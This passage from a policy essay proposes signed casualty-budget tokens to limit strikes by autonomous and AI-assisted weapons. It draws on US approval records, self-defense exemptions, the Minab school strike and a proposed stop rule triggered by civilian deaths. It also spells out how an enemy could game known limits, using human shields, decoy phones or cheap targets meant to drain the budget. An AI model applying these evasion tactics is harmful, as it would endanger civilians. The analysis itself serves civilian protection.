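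A warning that the budget has run out might make a pilot reconsider, but on an autonomous mission it is only logged. Weapons that operate with nobody there to read such a warning already exist. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that used AI to identify its targets and killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that once the drones take off toward a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead" there.

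Holding the strike and asking a human is the most flexible response, but it depends on a radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that no human can act as a fail-safe in the conditions that make autonomy necessary. The designer should therefore make the strike lapse if no answer comes, as with any check that can't finish, since otherwise anyone who jammed the link could remove the limit. The issuer can make such lapses less likely by giving each drone a larger share of the budget before launch.

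### How far this departs from American policy

The old American system was closest to holding and asking for approval, because a strike above the cutoff went to the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated the decision. The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff let regional commanders set their own cutoff if neither the secretary nor the president had set one. The instruction also said that the method did not limit self-defense and should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

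A hard refusal would reverse that policy, because the casualty limit alone would stop a lawful attack and nobody could overrule it. Holding a strike until someone increases the budget would partly reverse the policy, because the limit would still delay the attack.

Commanders would probably complain about waiting for a top-up, as they have complained about delays before. Adams (2017) objected that when a strike exceeded the cutoff, the decision went to the highest levels of government, far from the commanders with immediate tactical control. The Pentagon let the commander of the war against ISIS approve riskier strikes, and Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) noted that requests to higher headquarters took time and could let fleeting targets escape. The commander's deputy could also approve such strikes, according to Air & Space Forces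 Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. The power to grant top-ups would likely move down the chain of command similarly, toward the people who most want the strikes.

### "100 times out of 100"

The best account of how such requests went comes from Peter Gersten, who had become deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against ISIS. He told Defense Daily that when he expected a strike to exceed the cutoff, he first called General MacFarland, who eventually told him to stop calling and ask Central Command. Gersten sometimes woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, at night to ask for a value of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. When there was time for a discussion, it took hours.

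The record from the 2003 invasion of Iraq is similar. Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq* reported that commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly got approval for all of the more than 50 they proposed. Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, as quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up*, calls the approvals "pretty much pro forma". The counts in both sources seem to come from one Air Force general, Michael Moseley, so neither confirms the other.

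The requirement to ask may still have had an effect, because staff may drop or change the worst proposals before they ask. An officer who has to defend a strike to the president has a good reason to bring only strong cases. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners for the 2003 war started with more than 11,000 aimpoints and briefed President Bush on a list of 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates. They threw out many targets, found less harmful ways to hit others, and struck 20 with high estimates. These numbers differ from Moseley's, perhaps because the two men were counting different things.

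Gersten doesn't say how many strikes his staff gave up or redesigned, so his account can't show how much of this happened in his own headquarters. "100 times out of 100" may be a figure of speech, but it does suggest that urgent requests were approved quickly and with little scrutiny. Most requests for a top-up during a mission would be urgent.

A ledger could supply the missing number by recording how many held strikes staff redesigned or dropped before asking for a top-up. If the checker held 60 strikes and staff redesigned or dropped 40 of them, the issuer might approve top-ups for all of the remaining 20. The approval rate would be 100 percent, even though holding the strikes had led staff to redesign or drop two-thirds of them.

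Routine approval would do more damage to a budget than to a cutoff value, because top-ups accumulate. Suppose the mission asks for 20 more whenever it runs out and stops at the first refusal. If the issuer grants each request with probability $a$, the expected total budget is

$$200 + 20 \times \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

An issuer who grants half of the requests raises the expected total to 220. Granting 90% raises it to 380, granting 98% raises it to 1,180, and granting every request removes the limit.

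A top-up should cover a single strike, as an exception to the cutoff does. If the strike on the missile launcher has a charge of 5 and the balance is 3, the issuer could grant exactly 2, valid only for that strike's number. A general top-up of 50 would leave 48 after that strike, which could then be used for strikes on supply trucks.

### Who signs for more

As Just Security explains, Senator Schiff's bill would make one named commander legally answerable for each engagement or type of engagement. A token system could apply the same principle to each top-up with little extra work, because the issuer already has to sign it. The signing key would have to belong to a person rather than an office. The ledger could then store that person's name with the balance, the target, the estimate and the time the decision took. This would make it easy to find an officer who had approved fifty requests in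 under a minute each. However, officers wary of being held accountable might refuse sound requests, or sign a much larger budget at the start so that nobody has to ask for more.

The issuer's superiors could also require a signature from someone more senior as the total grows. For a budget of 200, the issuer might be able to raise the total to 220 and the regional commander to 260, while any higher total would need the defense secretary's signature. These steps should depend on the total granted, not the number of requests, because otherwise one large request could avoid them. The total should also carry over to any new token for the same forces and area, so that the issuer can't get around the limits by replacing the token.

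Adams's complaint about distant decision-makers is weaker here. A defense secretary is well placed to decide whether a mission that has already put 260 people at risk should endanger more, even though someone that far away cannot easily judge whether a particular house hides a machine gun. However, the token cannot restrain whoever is at the top of the chain. The Israeli military set a daily limit of 500 endangered civilians and dropped it after two days.

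### Keeping an exemption for self-defense

No army is likely to accept a system that leaves soldiers to die because earlier strikes have used up the casualty budget, so some exemption for self-defense is probably unavoidable. Under the 2015 instruction, which covers troops in contact with the enemy, the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. But staff can apply the self-defense label too broadly, and the officials who described Talon Anvil said that unit did so.

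A reasonable compromise is to let these strikes go ahead but still charge them to the budget. The strike for the patrol would take the balance from 3 to −2, and the checker would then refuse any other strike that carried a charge until the issuer made up the deficit. A false claim of self-defense would therefore leave the mission with less budget for other strikes, though this would do little to deter staff whose balance was already −40 and who expected no top-up.

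The token could add some conditions:

- Only a person in the unit under attack, or the commander responsible for it, may sign the claim. The mission software may not, and an attack on an empty drone should not count.
- The claim covers a small area and expires after perhaps 20 minutes.
- Somebody outside the unit compares every claim with the video and the unit's recorded position.

A patrol could send the signed claim directly to a drone overhead, which might work even when the link to headquarters was down. These conditions would not stop a determined liar, but the liar would have to sign a false statement about a particular place and time.

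Even if commanders use the exemption honestly, the budget limits only the strikes they could choose not to make. Those are nearly all the strikes in a campaign against fixed targets, but may be very few in a street battle. If the exemption covered partner forces, as American rules allow, most of the coalition's 81 weapon engagements on the day of the Mosul disaster might have been exempt, including the one that killed 105 civilians.

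### An enemy who knows the number

An enemy who knows the limits can work out how many civilians it takes to protect a target. If each person beside the target adds one casualty to the estimate, the number needed is one more than the cap for a single strike or the balance left in the budget, whichever is lower. With a cap of 20 and a balance of 200, the enemy needs 21 people. With the same cap, it needs four when the balance falls to three, and one when the balance reaches zero.

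General Deptula, who criticized the zero cutoff value, told Defense Daily that if the law banned every attack that was certain to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians to create a "legal sanctuary", as many have done anyway. At a balance of zero, the checker would impose such a ban on every weapon under the token.

An enemy could also try to use up the budget. If it parked ten worthless trucks, each among 20 civilians, and the mission software struck them all, the strikes would use up a budget of 200 expected casualties. This works only against an attacker who ignores proportionality, since 20 expected casualties are plainly excessive for a worthless truck. The attacker could prevent it by setting a low casualty limit for trucks, or by programming the software to strike only targets with enough military value for each expected casualty. Shielding a valuable target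 with civilians is harder to counter, because the attacker has a real reason to strike it.

The enemy might not need real people to raise the estimate for an ammunition store. If the estimator counted phones, as the Israeli model did, a box of switched-on phones could raise it without putting anyone in danger.

Additional Protocol I prohibits using civilians as shields, but under it one side's violation does not release the other from its duties toward civilians. American policy distinguishes between voluntary and involuntary shields. DVIDS's *U.S. Military Works to Avoid Civilian Deaths, Collateral Damage* quotes a defense official who contrasted protesters who volunteer to stay at a military site with people whom a government forces to stay there, such as the foreign hostages Iraq used in 1991. The Joint Chiefs treat volunteers as willing participants in the fighting who have lost their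 protection, a view that other lawyers dispute. People whom the enemy has forced or tricked into staying remain protected, as does anyone whose status is unknown.

A budget that followed this policy would count hostages in full, which rewards the enemy for taking them. Counting them at less than that would make it easier to kill people who had done nothing wrong, so the full count seems right despite the incentive. The attacker can also look for a less harmful weapon. When Deptula commanded patrols over northern Iraq, Iraqi forces put missile launchers beside mosques, so he had his aircraft loaded with 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. A budget would encourage choices like that, because a less harmful strike would leave more of the budget for later.

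Secrecy would also help. An enemy who doesn't know the balance can't tell whether four hostages are enough, and may decide not to take any. But the enemy can learn something by watching which targets survive, and the public can't judge whether a secret limit is too high. The military could reveal the limit after the mission. To prove that nobody had changed it, the military could publish a fingerprint of the token before the mission, a short code computed from the token's exact contents. If the token included a long random number, nobody could find the budget by trying every likely value, but anyone could check the code once the token became public.

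### A stop triggered by deaths

Every response so far depends on a casualty estimate, and for some of the worst strikes that estimate was bad or missing. Human Rights Watch found that none of the 50 air strikes the United States launched at Iraqi leaders in 2003 killed its intended target, and that four of them killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these strikes because it thought there was no time. Nobody halted the strikes during major combat, partly because the process for assessing their results, which a senior official called "broken", could not keep up with the fighting.

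Hudson's civilian stop rule, proposed in July 2026, addresses this kind of failure. Grave civilian harm would suspend the AI targeting system in comparable missions, whatever the estimates had been. Hudson argues that this would reinforce a duty militaries already have, to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. That duty concerns a single attack, but the proposal would extend it to every mission like the one that went wrong. Hudson also cites a Red Cross recommendation to retest or suspend military AI systems when concerns about their reliability or legality emerge.

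The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes a bill in Congress that would let the Pentagon suspend an AI system that failed to meet the bill's requirements, but civilian deaths alone would not trigger a suspension. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills covers reviews or investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

The strike on the school in Minab shows how much depends on the standard of evidence. Within a week, the press reported that a preliminary US inquiry pointed to American responsibility. Most of the 38-day campaign still lay ahead, so a stop then could have affected thousands of strikes. A rule that waited for a finished investigation would not have stopped any of them, because the Pentagon had still not published its findings on October 23, almost eight months after the attack, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final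 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The proposal also leaves "grave" and "comparable" undefined. If one strike in a thousand caused grave harm, then at 355 strikes a day it would happen about every three days. If each review took two weeks, the system would almost never be running. Hudson could fairly reply that a system with that record should be off. Commanders would answer that enemies could then shut the system down by keeping hostages in their headquarters or faking evidence of a massacre.

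A token system would allow a narrower pause, which would be easier to defend. The ledger would show which estimator, database and images were used to calculate each charge, so the issuer could suspend only the strikes that relied on the same faulty source. A drone out of contact would not receive the order to suspend strikes, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

Investigators would still have to work out what went wrong. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, while Just Security refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If both are true, switching off Maven would stop its recommendations but leave in place the commanders who bypassed the warnings. Somebody also has to decide when the pause ends. If the commander who wants the strikes makes that decision, requests to resume could become as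 routine as Gersten's calls to Austin.
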